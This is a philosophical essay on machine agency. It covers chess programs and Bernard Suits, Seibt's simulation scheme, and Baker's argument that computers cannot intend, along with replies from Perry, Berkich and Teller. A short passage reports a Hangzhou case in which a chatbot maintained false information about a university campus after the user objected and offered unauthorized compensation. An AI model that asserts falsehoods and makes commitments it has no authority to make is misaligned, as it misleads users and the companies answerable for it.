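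A defender of machine calculation can answer that the surroundings often do favour one interpretation of a circuit. If the circuit is connected to a dispenser that drops seven coins, then five, and then moves twelve coins to another tray, its voltages correspond to numbers of coins whether or not anybody is watching. This answer matters for robots because cameras and motors connect their internal states to real cups. Searle would reply that the connections are only more causes and effects, and that a stomach also takes things in and puts things out. Both sides accept that the machine's sum is correct but disagree about whether it is a sum independently of its users. A calculator is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that machines do things on their own account.

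### Who plays when a program plays

When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an IBM engineer sat across from him, read the computer's moves from a screen and moved the pieces by hand. Nobody says the engineer beat Kasparov. A robot arm that moves the pieces does the engineer's job, so whatever we conclude about playing chess, moving the pieces is the least important part of it.

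Chess is nearly as formal as arithmetic. People play it by post, on screens, or with bottle caps for missing pawns, and a bishop's move is the same move in each case. But form alone is not quite enough. If a cat knocks a bishop along an open diagonal onto a legal square, the players will still put the piece back, because the change of position counts as a move only if a player makes it on her turn.

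Before it moves a piece, a chess program compares the replies its opponent could make. The simplest kind scores the resulting positions by counting material, with a pawn worth 1 point and a queen 9. Suppose the program is playing White and can take a pawn with its queen. If Black does not take the queen in return, White is 1 point ahead. If Black does, White is 8 points behind. White could instead make a knight move after which Black's replies leave White either level or 3 points ahead. The program scores each move as if Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so the capture scores −8, the knight move scores 0, and the program selects the knight move. Many current programs estimate the value of a position with a neural network instead of counting pieces, but they still compare replies in this way.

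We can explain the knight move by pointing out that taking the pawn would have lost the queen. This threat affected the program's choice, since the program would have taken the pawn if the black piece threatening the queen had stood elsewhere. Those who say that the program plays can cite this sensitivity to the position and the fact that it wins.

Their opponents say that playing is more than producing good moves. Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that players voluntarily accept rules that make their goal harder to reach, because accepting them makes the game possible. A chess player could get her opponent's king off the board by picking it up, but she refrains because that would leave no game to win. An ordinary chess program does not refrain from illegal moves in this way, because its list of candidate moves contains only legal ones.

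Hakli and Seibt, in *Sociality and Normativity for Robots* (2017), summarise a scale by Johannes Brandl and Frank Esken that helps us decide how much understanding of rules to demand. At the lowest stage, animals conform to regularities that dominant members of the group enforce, as chimpanzees do in their treatment of infants. At the next, people follow a rule because others expect it. Three-year-olds who protest when someone breaks a rule have reached this stage. At the highest stage, people understand that the rule applies to every case of its kind, whatever anyone expects. Brandl and Esken reserve full social agency for the highest stage and think robots unlikely to reach it.

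The highest stage is too demanding as a condition for playing, because it would exclude three-year-olds from hide-and-seek. The middle stage would include them and still exclude the usual chess program, which registers no expectations and never protests. But a programmer could add a routine that rejects an opponent's illegal move and displays a complaint, and many chess apps have one. Anyone who considers such a routine irrelevant must think the protest has to come from someone who cares about the game. That may be true of playing in the full sense, though a bored professional who plays only for the fee also seems to be playing chess.

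In chess, then, the formal structure is largely what makes something a move, provided that the participants accept its source as one of the players. But whether the source is also playing depends on what we require of a player, and answering that means considering the standpoint of the performer, as someone for whom the rules count as rules.

### Who is bound when a machine promises

A promise puts somebody under an obligation, so there has to be somebody who owes, but it need not come with any particular experience. A man who says "I promise to pay you back" without meaning it has still promised, and his creditor will accuse him of breaking his word if he doesn't pay. He also remains bound by the promise while he is asleep.

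People now rely on what machines tell them. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that he could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket being issued. But the answer linked to a page on the same website stating that the airline did not consider such requests after travel. Moffatt bought tickets in both directions, applied within a week of the first purchase and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline. An employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

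The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

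The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, although people often cite the case as if it had held the airline to its chatbot's promise. Negligent misrepresentation requires a claimant to show that the other side owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. None of this requires a promise, and a carelessly worded poster could meet the same conditions. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, therefore describes the decision as a small step beyond earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today also points out that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court.

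The decision illustrates how a binding act differs from a calculation. Moffatt had paid $794.98 for one flight and $845.38 for the other, which makes $1,640.36, but Rivers put the total at $1,630.36. He also added a reduced fare of $380, charges of $62.12 and tax of $22.11 and got $474.23, when the sum is $464.23. On his own figures, the damages should have been $670.88, but he awarded $650.88. His authority to decide the claim did not make his additions correct, but it did make his order binding, so the airline had to pay the amount he had written down. A calculator displaying the correct amount would not have obliged the airline to pay anything.

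A Chinese court has since considered a machine that did utter a promise. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that in June 2025 a man named Liang was using an AI service to look up a university for his sibling's application. The service gave him false information about a campus and maintained it when he objected. It then generated an offer of 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong, and suggested that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan.

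The court dismissed his claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. It held that an AI lacks "civil subject status" and so, as Beijing Review (2026) explains, cannot make a legally binding commitment. The court also rejected the idea that the company had made the promise through its machine. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the output did not express the company's intention, and an AI cannot serve as anyone's agent or representative. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that nobody had authorised the system to make binding promises, and that Liang had shown no harm.

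In Hangzhou, the words of a promise appeared on a screen but bound nobody. A person with authority to commit the company could have bound it by typing the same sentence. This is the best evidence so far for the claim that execution cannot be simulated, because the complete form of a promise was produced without a promise being made.

Yet the missing promisor need not have been a subject of experience. If the company had set up the system to make offers on its behalf, as a car park owner does with a ticket machine, a court might well have held the company to those offers. Companies owe money and keep or break contracts, though a company such as Air Canada has no felt execution. Lawmakers could even give an AI system assets and legal standing without changing its code, and its promises would then bind it in law. Defenders of the first-person requirement can answer that companies have obligations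 only because people founded them and act for them, and that there would be no obligations if nobody understood what it is to owe something. This is plausible, but it makes first-person subjects a condition of the practice of promising rather than of each promise.

### Acting as if

Moffatt bought tickets and Liang went to court, and neither was playing a game with the machine. Yet one popular account holds that people who deal with robots are playing make-believe. On this account, the robot's greeting or promise is an act in a story, much as a stick is a horse in a child's game.

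In her own chapter of the 2017 volume, Seibt distinguishes several cases that this account treats as one. A child who ties her stick to a branch treats the stick as a horse, and the stick contributes nothing. When two people play king and subject, both behave in ways that resemble the real ceremony. A customer who hands over a receipt isn't pretending, because an existing convention makes the receipt count as proof of payment. The question is which description fits interactions with robots. Someone who greets her car is in the child's position, but when a humanoid robot raises its hand in return, it completes the greeting, so the exchange at least resembles a fictional interaction.

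Seibt argues that fiction nevertheless cannot explain social dealings with robots. The roboticist Cynthia Breazeal had described her field's aim as building robots that people interact with as if each robot were a person. But in Seibt's view, calling something a person means making commitments towards it, and commitments are all or nothing, so someone who pretends to make one has not made it. When an actor playing Romeo promises Juliet that he will return, the promise is Romeo's, and the actor has committed himself only to playing the part. Making the usual movements in the right setting is also enough to perform many social acts, so someone who nods to a neighbour as a private joke has still greeted him.

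The French philosopher Manuel Rebuschi starts closer to fiction and reaches a similar conclusion. In *Drôles d’objets ou drôles d’interactions ?*, Rebuschi (2021) borrows the philosopher Kendall Walton's idea that props prescribe what we are to imagine, and proposes that people "see double" when they face a robot. They see both a motorised object and the being that seems to animate it. They also act double, like a video-game player who kills a monster by pressing a button. But the player can put the game down, whereas a robot moves about the room and draws people in. Rebuschi compares this to a parent whose child has lost a comforter. The parent does not believe that the toy is alive, but will still search for hours and telephone the neighbours, which nobody would do for a prop in a game. Rebuschi concludes that make-believe fits robots only in part.

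People probably differ in the attitude they take to a robot's mind. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, lists fictionalism as one attitude users may take, alongside realism, agnosticism and several others. *Sociomorphing, Not Anthropomorphizing*, a later talk on Seibt's approach, challenges the assumption that users project imaginary human capacities onto robots. On this account, users often perceive non-human social capacities that the robots really have.

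If robots are not characters in a fiction, we need another way to describe what they contribute to an interaction. Seibt proposes breaking the interaction into its component processes and asking how far each participant realises each one. A process may occur in full, or a system may simulate it in one of five ways, which she calls replicating, imitating, mimicking, displaying and approximating, in descending order of completeness. Suppose a greeting has three components: noticing the other person, raising a hand and intending the gesture as a greeting. Each component can occur in full or be simulated in any of the five ways, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles for one participant and 216 × 216 = 46,656 for a pair. A robot might fully realise the hand-raising, approximate the noticing and only display the intention.

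This is more informative than asking whether the robot "really" greets anyone, and it shows that the slogan about execution is too coarse for acts with several parts. Functionalists would go further. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, so an intention, for example, is a state that arises from beliefs and aims and then guides behaviour until the aim is reached. On this view, if a machine replicates every function of intending, it intends, and a sixth possibility adds nothing. Those who deny this must hold that intending in full is more than replicating its functions. Seibt leaves open whether future robots could replicate intending, so both sides can use her scheme to state their positions, but it doesn't decide between them. The fact that commitments are all or nothing doesn't decide it either, because we would still have to find out which beings can make them.

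### The movement is real

Searle's storm has an obvious disadvantage as a model for robots, because a simulated storm wets nobody, while a robot arm that tips a full cup will soak the counter. Hubert, in *simulation*, cites the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee, who distinguished simulations, which map a system onto symbols, from realisations, which take over its function and which we judge by how well they perform it. By this distinction, the robot arm is a realisation of a lift. If anything about it is merely simulated, it must be the doing, since the motion and its results are as real as a human arm's.

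Searle considered a robot version of his room in which, unknown to him, some of the characters he receives come from a robot's camera and some of those he hands out control its motors. He says he still understands nothing, although he is now in effect moving the robot's limbs. If someone asked the man in the room why he was lifting the cup, he would reply that he didn't know he was lifting one, so in Anscombe's terms he has no practical knowledge of the lift. But this is a fact about the man, and the candidate for lifting the cup is the robot. He is only a part of it, much as a nerve cell in the woman's spine helps to lift her cup without knowing anything about cups.

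This is the robot's version of what Searle called the systems reply, according to which the whole system understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. He accused his critics of begging the question, because their only reason for saying the system understood was that it gave the right answers, and his example was meant to show that right answers are not enough. The accusation is fair against anyone who argues only from the answers. But Searle also assumes that whatever goes on inside the man must be available to him, and that stones and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff to have a mind, and his critics deny both assumptions.

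Thomas Fuchs, a German psychiatrist and philosopher, argues in *In Defence of the Human Being* (2021) that machines lack experience because experience belongs to living bodies. An organism has to keep itself alive, and it feels how well it is doing through hunger, fatigue and pain, so things matter to it before it thinks about them. On his view, a program may reproduce the patterns of such a life without anyone living it. A simulated metabolism digests no food, and a robot that displays tiredness has no fatigue to recover from. For Fuchs, the living being as a whole is what acts, and it is a "first-person subject" in the sense that it feels itself executing the act.

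Functionalists can grant Fuchs's point about digestion, which is like raining because real food must be broken down, but they deny that acting is like digesting. They say that a movement is an action because of how aims and information guide it, and that a machine could be organised in the same way without being alive. Fuchs would object that nothing is an aim unless something is at stake for the one who has it. Here each side assumes what the other disputes, since Fuchs treats being alive as part of what it is to do something, while functionalists treat doing as a role that many kinds of thing could fill.

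Bickhard takes an intermediate position. He agrees with Fuchs that a real participant in social life needs a stake in the world, and concludes that present robots only simulate sociality. But he explains this stake by the way a system is organised. Some systems persist only as long as they keep exchanging energy and matter with their surroundings. A candle flame is a simple example, since its heat melts the wax and draws in the air that keep it burning. Organisms maintain themselves in far more complicated ways, and what helps them do so is good for them in a sense that does not depend on an observer. Bickhard thinks it may be possible to build robots with this kind of organisation, and that they would be social rather than simulate sociality.

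Searle also thought that Martians with a different chemistry might have minds, and compared this to the question of whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. But we can test for photosynthesis by measuring the sugar it produces. To recognise a mind in a Martian, we would have to rely on its behaviour or its internal organisation, and Searle does not accept either as sufficient in a computer.

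Suppose a woman who has lost an arm uses a motorised prosthesis, with the same gripper and controller as the arm on the counter, to put a cup on the shelf. Hardly anyone would deny that she lifts the cup, so a movement that relies on motors and software can still be an action. Fuchs can say that the lift is hers because she is alive and feels what she is doing. A functionalist can say that it is hers because her aims and beliefs guide it. Comparing her with the arm on the counter does not settle who is right, because that arm lacks life, feelings, aims and beliefs.

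## A computer that prints "I": the argument that machines cannot form intentions

The robot arm on the counter has neither beliefs nor aims, so it is an easy case for anyone who denies that machines act. Baker took on a harder case in *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981). She granted that computers have thoughts, at least in the weak sense of internal states with a content such as "2 + 2 = 4", but argued that they still cannot act. She wrote that an agent must be able to form intentions, which requires an irreducible first-person perspective. Machines lack this perspective, so she concluded that they are not agents.

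She used "first-person perspective" to mean the capacity for I-thoughts, not a private inner world that only its owner can inspect. She accepted that people may become self-conscious only by living in a group. The argument also does not rely on what it feels like to act. If the argument succeeds, a robot with cameras, plans and a large store of knowledge still does not act in the proper sense until it can think of itself as itself.

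### What an intention contains

Baker treated the link between agency and intention as a matter of definition. Agents need not put their intentions into words, since people often mean to get to a lecture on time without telling themselves so. She took her account of intending from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to be disposed to think thoughts of the form "I shall do A" and to endorse them. He called the contents of these thoughts "practitions", to distinguish them from propositions.

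Suppose Jones looks at a railway timetable and concludes, "I shall be late home." He has accepted a proposition about himself, which he can believe without doing anything. When he thinks "I shall go home" and means it, he connects himself with going home in a way that tends to make him go. Castañeda located the difference in how the thought joins its subject to its predicate.

For Baker, the thought that moves Jones to go home has to be about himself as himself. If he had forgotten his own name and thought only that Jones should go home, he might wait for Jones to leave, not realizing that he was Jones. Some intentions seem to contain no "I", as when Jake intends Dan to go home. Baker replied that this is partly a prescription for Dan, and that as far as it is an intention, it concerns something Jake himself will do, such as telling Dan to leave.

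Baker also argued that some of the beliefs an intention presupposes are I-thoughts. Woodrow Wilson intended to make the world safe for democracy, so he must have believed that he was in a position to influence other nations, and he could not have believed that the outcome was already fixed whatever he intended. Baker concluded that nobody can intend to bring something about while regarding that part of his own future as closed, but she did not infer that determinism is false. On her account, if Wilson had lost his memory and read that President Wilson's future was closed, he could still have formed intentions, as long as he did not realise that he was Wilson.

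### The millionaire on the sheep farm

Baker invented a story to show that "I" is more than a convenient substitute for the speaker's name. Kidnappers seize J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire, hit him on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont. He wakes up without his memory and barely makes a living on a sheep farm. The newspapers are full of stories about the missing millionaire, so he believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but he does not believe that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery and, around the same time, reads that J. Johnson's empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson is a pauper.

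Johnson can hold either belief without the other, so they are different beliefs, although both are about him. Baker used a notation from Castañeda for the belief that Johnson would express with "I", writing that Johnson believes that *he\** is wealthy. The asterisk shows that Johnson is thinking of himself in the first person. Baker called this perspective irreducible because, whatever name or description of Johnson we put in place of "he\*", we can imagine him being confused enough to believe one thing and not the other.

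Oedipus had more evidence than Johnson. When he ordered a search for Laius's killer, he was talking about himself without knowing it. He knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man and his party at a crossroads, but he still did not conclude that he was the killer.

The connection with action is clearest in an anecdote Perry (1979) tells about himself in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. (An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who says it, where and when.) He was following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and the trail grew thicker with every lap. Then he realised that he was the shopper. Until then, his belief that that shopper was making a mess had kept him walking. Once he believed "I am making a mess", he stopped and straightened the sack in his cart. The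 belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain this change only if we assume that he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I".

### Why Baker thought no program could supply it

A programmer can easily make a computer print "I am in state S", where "I" refers to the computer. But the "me" in "Don't drink me" on a bottle of poison also refers to the bottle, and nobody thinks the bottle has a perspective. Baker declined to say what a machine would have to do to convince her, because philosophers can't give sufficient conditions for recognising other minds either. We recognise self-conscious beings by how they talk, act and follow conventions, and we can't describe those conventions without using the language of self-consciousness. She also said we might conceivably be justified one day in ascribing a first-person perspective to a machine. This is hard to reconcile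 with her conclusion that no computer can ever have a will of its own, so in the rest of her argument she has to show more than that we lack a test.

Baker's main argument starts from the fact that a program transforms information according to rules. A programmed first-person perspective would therefore require a rule that leads from third-person information to an I-thought. The case of Oedipus suggests that no amount of third-person information compels this step, and people take it in such varied circumstances that Baker thought it futile to look for a rule covering them all. An inference to an I-thought also seems to need another I-thought among its premises. Oedipus could not have discovered that he was his father's killer if he had had no first-person beliefs to begin with. If self-conscious beings have no rule for adding to their I-thoughts, Baker reasoned, there is still less hope of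 a rule that would give a machine its first. Better hardware would not help either, unless it could put a computer into a situation like Johnson's, which we cannot describe without "he\*".

She also noted that self-conscious speakers cannot be mistaken about whom they mean by "I". If Smith complains of heartburn, she may be having a mild heart attack, but nobody will tell her that the heartburn is Ralph's. If she says "I am six feet tall", she may be wrong about her height, but she can't think that "I" means somebody else. Baker then imagined a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and about another computer, R. Q keeps the two apart in the third person, but systematically answers as if it were R when the answer calls for "I". It might print that Q has 40 files and R has 90, and then "I have 90 files". Baker concluded that for a machine, "I" is just another name.

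The comparison is not quite fair, because Smith's immunity concerns what she thinks, whereas Q's error lies in what it prints. People make errors of Q's kind too. Some toddlers call themselves "you" because everyone else calls them that, and we don't conclude that they can't tell themselves from their parents. The example of heartburn is also doubtful. In *Understanding 'I'*, a review of José Bermúdez's book of the same name, Cappelen and Dever (2017) consider someone whose pain centres are connected to another person's teeth. Her pain would then be evidence of his toothache, and she could be wrong about whose toothache it was. This leaves the example of height, which shows only that Smith takes "I" to refer to herself. By Baker's own account, the "I" that Q prints also refers to Q. Q lacks any idea of what the word refers to, but Baker needed to prove that no machine could have one.

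In *Machine Intentions*, Don Berkich (2018) thinks Baker understated her conclusion. "Machines are not agents" could be true today and false in ten years, but her title says that computers *can't* act. He strengthens her argument with the claim that machines necessarily lack the first-person perspective. The argument is then that every machine is designed and programmed, that whatever is designed and programmed works only by applying rules to separate items of input, and that whatever works only in that way lacks self-consciousness. This version is more threatening to roboticists, but it is easier to refute, because a single possible machine that forms intentions would be a counterexample.

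Berkich denies that intentions require I-thoughts, and he rejects Baker's account of what a program is. He does not claim that any robot is self-conscious, and he thinks it would be daft for a roboticist to say so.

### Intending without "I"

Berkich offers Davidson's account of acting for a reason as an alternative to Castañeda's. On Davidson's account, someone acts for a reason when a pro attitude and a belief cause the action in the right way, and this definition contains no "I". Baker could object that the belief itself contains one. The woman who comes home after dark believes that by flipping the switch *she* will turn on the light, which looks like an I-thought. Berkich replies by distinguishing de dicto from de re beliefs. If her belief is de dicto, it includes a particular way of thinking of herself, and she has it only if she thinks "by flipping the switch I will turn on the light".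 If it is de re, it is about a certain person, however she thinks of that person. Berkich argues that a robot could have a de re belief about itself, since this requires self-representation but not self-consciousness.

However, a de re belief about oneself doesn't explain why one acts, as Perry argued. Suppose there are mirrors at both ends of the supermarket counter, and Perry sees a reflection of a reflection of himself, which he takes for the messy shopper on the other side. He points and says, "He is making a mess." His belief is true, and it is about John Perry. But he speeds up to catch the man instead of stopping to look in his own cart.

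Berkich's better suggestion is that people usually form intentions without representing themselves. Someone who wants light and believes that flipping the switch lights the room simply flips the switch. Her belief doesn't refer to any person, so a mirror can't mislead her about who she is. Berkich adds that I-thoughts would often take too long. A caveman named Thog who had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the saber-toothed tiger" before climbing would very likely die because of the delay.

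Thog's hurry is a weaker objection to Baker than it seems. Castañeda defined intending as a disposition, and Baker did not require anyone to put an intention into words, so Thog need not recite anything before he climbs. Perhaps it is enough that he would think "I am climbing" if he had time. But it is unclear what would show that he has this disposition. If climbing away from the tiger shows it, then a squirrel that does the same has it too. If he must be able to say "I am climbing" when asked, we exclude every creature without language. The example still raises a problem for Baker, because an I-thought seems to contribute nothing to getting Thog up the tree, however fast he could think it.

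Cappelen and Dever make the same point about less urgent actions. Herman sees that his daughter Nora is in danger, wants her not to be hurt, and believes that she will be safe if the door is closed, so he closes it. None of the beliefs and desires in this explanation is about Herman. He doesn't even need to think that Nora is Herman's daughter.

Bermúdez argues that any explanation of an action is incomplete without an "I". In his example, François believes that François is about to be shot and that ducking under the table will save François. He wants François not to be shot, so he ducks. But someone could have the same beliefs and desire and not duck, because he believes that he is not François.

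Cappelen and Dever reply that this argument would prove too much. Alex's desire for water and her belief that there is water in the glass explain why she picks it up. She wouldn't have done so if somebody had tied her to the chair, or if she had believed that lifting the glass would cause everyone on earth to be tortured, but the explanation doesn't have to mention either possibility. It takes normal conditions for granted, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason why these should not include knowing who one is.

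The two cases differ in that Alex drinks as long as she has no belief about torture, while François needs more than the absence of the belief that he is somebody else. A man who had never considered whether he was François wouldn't duck either. Something has to connect his beliefs about François to his own legs. But Alex also needs a working arm, and that isn't one of her beliefs. So Bermúdez has shown that an agent's information must be connected to the agent's body, but it remains open whether this connection has to be a thought.

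According to a review of their book *The Inessential Indexical*, Cappelen and Dever suggest that each agent has an inventory of actions it is physically and psychologically able to perform. An intention leads to behaviour when its content matches an item in the inventory, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't need to notice the match. To operate a fax machine, for instance, I have to represent where the buttons are, but not myself or my fingers.

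The reviewer objects that I can find the buttons only by seeing and feeling how far they are from me. This is true of people, but it shows only that the information is gathered from a particular position, and the reviewer accepts that nobody has to think about that position. A camera on the ceiling could guide a robot arm to a button by measuring the gap between the button and the gripper.

Deliberation is a harder case for Cappelen and Dever. When Margo decides to play tennis, she compares several possible actions, all already in her inventory. According to the reviewer, she then intends her own playing. She might intend to make the philosopher Saul Kripke release his unpublished papers, but it would be strange for her to intend to perform his action of releasing them.

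This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people never need I-thoughts. But a chess program can compare a capture with a knight move without representing either as its own, because it selects only among the moves of the side it is playing. Something like "I" becomes necessary when the choice includes who will act. If two robots must decide which will fetch a box, a plan that assigns the job to "unit 7" is useless to a robot that cannot connect that name with its own wheels.

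### A robot that works out where it is

Berkich illustrates Baker's idea of programming with a wind-up toy car that came with a set of notched plastic disks. A child fitted a disk onto a spindle, and as it turned, the notches moved a lever that steered the wheels. Each disk sent the car along a single route, fixed in advance by whoever cut the notches. But programs can also take in information that no programmer supplied. A machine with sensors is more like a toy car with an echo-locator and a disk that cuts its own notches when the car meets an obstacle. Other programs learn by trial and error, evolve by mutation and selection, or write new programs.

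This answers the objection that a machine contains only what its programmer put in it. But Baker argued that one could have any amount of third-person information without having an I-thought, and this would hold whether the information came from a programmer or a camera. A robot that locates itself is a more direct test of her claim.

A robot has just been switched on in a corridor of four cells in a row. Its map shows doors at cells 1 and 3. It could be in any of the cells, so its software gives each a probability of 0.25. The robot's sensor reports a door with probability 0.8 when the robot is beside one and 0.2 when it isn't. The sensor now reports a door. Following Bayes' rule, the software multiplies each cell's probability by the probability of getting this report there. The results are 0.20, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to 0.50. Dividing each by 0.50 gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1.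 The robot is probably beside a door, but the two doors are equally likely.

It then drives two cells toward cell 4 without hitting the end wall. If its wheels have not slipped, it must have started in cell 1 or 2 and is now in cell 3 or 4. The odds are still 0.4 to 0.1, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the sensor reports a door again, the products are 0.64 and 0.04, and the probability that the robot is in cell 3 rises to about 0.94.

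Perry uses the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is. One of his examples is the author of a hiking guide who gets lost in the wilderness he has described. He still believes every sentence in his guidebook, but he doesn't move until he believes that *this* is the Mt. Tallac trail. The robot seems to make this step from description to action by following a rule. It starts with a map on which it does not appear and ends up able to drive to the right door.

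Baker could reply that the rule alone does not achieve this. The calculation produces a list of numbers, and nothing in the list indicates whose position they give. Suppose a faulty radio link feeds the robot the readings of a second robot elsewhere in the corridor. The software does the same sums correctly, but the result is an estimate of the second robot's position, and the first robot may drive into a wall. The numbers are about the robot's own position only if they come from the sensor on its body and control the wheels beneath it. An engineer made this connection with a cable, and it is neither a premise in the calculation nor the result of a rule.

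So Baker was right that third-person information and a rule are not enough, and that the process has to start with something that already concerns whatever is locating itself. But she assumed that this starting point had to be a belief, whereas a cable fills that role in the robot.

Teller, in *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical*, imagines a group of robots that handle even Perry's supermarket case in this way, and he describes them without using a single indexical. Each robot has its own colour, and they move around a grid surrounded by mirrors, so each robot's camera can see all of them, including itself. Instructions such as "Red robot: move to B5" appear on a board, and each robot's software has to determine whether the instruction is addressed to that robot. In one version, each robot has a register containing the name of its colour, which the software compares with the name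 on the board. In another, there is no register, so the software makes the robot stamp its feet and uses the camera to identify the colour of the robot that is stamping, since only one robot moves at a time. When the board shows that the red robot is trailing sugar from a torn bag, all the robots run the check, and only the red one patches its bag.

The stamping routine is a rule for finding out which of the visible robots one is. People use it too. Someone who can't find herself on a shop's security monitor may wave and look for the figure that waves. Baker maintained that there were no heuristics for this kind of discovery. Baker could answer that the woman relies on an earlier I-thought, that she herself is waving. But the robot needs no such thought, because the module that orders the stamping is connected to the robot's own feet.

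Teller concedes that if we have an independent reason to think that robots do not really act, his examples will not show that real action can do without indexicals. But Perry's story alone doesn't show that real action requires them, and using the story to prove that robots don't act begs the question. (Teller also argues that a robot can act on behalf of its designers, but this gives it only derived agency.) Baker's second premise is vulnerable to Teller's point about Perry's story because, apart from Castañeda's definition of intending, she supported it mainly with cases like Jones's, in which we cannot replace "I" with a name.

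In the corridor, the cable makes an I-thought unnecessary for the robot. The four numbers stand for cells, and nothing in the software stands for the robot, because there is only one set of wheels for the numbers to control. Perry thinks that much of human life works in the same way. In Perry (2022), *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, he complains that critics took him to believe in a mental "I", when he had meant that the word is essential for conveying certain information, such as why someone suddenly stopped his cart. When he sees a full mug of beer arrive, he needs no inner word for himself, because his perception already gives him information about what is in front of *him*, and the movement of his arm will bring the mug to *his* lips. Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, goes further and argues that if thinking is computation with inner representations, there are no indexical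 thoughts at all. If so, the lack of them could not distinguish machines from people.

Teller's robots come closer to having I-thoughts, since they have a name for themselves and can lose it. Suppose we give the red robot a weight sensor that starts the patching routine whenever its bag gets lighter, then erase its register, take down the mirrors and cut off the stamping routine. The robot still patches its bag when the sensor detects a loss, but it does not respond to a notice that the red robot is trailing sugar. It is now in much the same position as J. Johnson reading the newspaper. Its software can store the information that the red robot is leaking without storing anything that makes it patch its own bag.

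Baker denied that machines could exhibit such a difference. She said that a self-defrosting refrigerator simply defrosts a refrigerator that happens to be itself, and that a computer scanning itself is no different. She is right about the refrigerator, but to describe the red robot we have to distinguish the information that *it\** is leaking from the information that the red robot is leaking. We could avoid the asterisk by describing the robot's circuits instead, but a physiologist could in principle also describe the difference between Johnson's two beliefs in terms of his nerve cells. If being describable in this way meant that the robot had no first-person perspective, Johnson would have none either.

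The robot's self-reference is nevertheless very limited. It can match a name and start a routine, but it can't wonder what it would be like to be the green robot, or recognise one of its stored sentences as its own thought. Baker listed vanity, self-deception, self-esteem and self-loathing among the attitudes that depend on thinking of oneself in the first person, and no register or weight sensor provides them. The wiring supplies the part of an I-thought that guides behaviour, but not the part that lets someone think about herself. Baker's argument excludes the robot only if action requires both.

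### What Baker conceded

Baker herself came to think that it does not. Even in 1981 she accepted that dogs and chimpanzees do things intentionally in a lesser sense, although she thought they could not entertain propositions and so could not be agents in the full sense. But she denied that machines were capable of "intentional behavior of any kind". In her later work she developed a theory of the difference between people and animals.

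Baker, in *Cartesianism and the First-Person Perspective*, distinguishes two stages of the first-person perspective. At the rudimentary stage, which human infants share with dogs, cows and perhaps all mammals, a conscious subject perceives and deals with the world from its own position. An infant who draws back from a looming figure is at this stage. At the robust stage, someone can conceive of herself as herself, and so can wonder how she will die, make a contract or write a will. This requires a concept of oneself, which people acquire as they learn a language, and learning a language requires a community that speaks it. Baker says a person can already act intentionally at the rudimentary stage, and at the robust stage she can also conceive of herself as doing so.

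Berkich quotes Baker's example of a dog that has buried a bone and later reasons roughly like this: want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there. The dog reasons from its own point of view but needs no concept of itself. Baker calls this minimal agency and distinguishes it from the rational and moral agency of people. Berkich also reports her argument that artifacts are no less real than natural objects just because people make them for a purpose. She observed that technology had already blurred the boundary between the two, as with rats that have electrodes in their brains and viruses engineered to kill cancer cells.

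This revision gives up the second premise of the 1981 argument, at least for simple actions. If the dog digs up its bone intentionally without any I-thoughts, a robot's lack of I-thoughts doesn't show that it fails to act when it drives to a door. *Agency and the First Person* even suggests that agency, understood as a power of reflexive change, can help explain first-person thought, rather than the other way around. A being would then not need to think "I" before it could act.

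Baker's new account of how people reach the robust stage also weakens her claim about rules. As Berkich points out, she does not explain the transition, yet children make it as they grow up. They do so without following a rule that leads from third-person information to I-thoughts. If the lack of such a rule proved that a machine could never become self-conscious, it would prove the same about infants. Baker says that infants have a "remote capacity", a capacity to acquire a capacity. A healthy baby, for example, can't ride a bicycle but has the capacity to learn. This describes the difference between an infant and a puppy without explaining it, and leaves open whether a machine could have such a capacity too. Alan Turing, whom Berkich quotes on this point, proposed in 1950 to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it.

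Baker now accepted a kind of evidence for the robust stage that she had earlier dismissed. She called the use of sentences such as "I wonder how I will die" conclusive evidence that someone has reached that stage. Language models can produce such sentences, so "use" has to mean more than producing the words, as she had said in 1981 about computers that print "I" or "pain".

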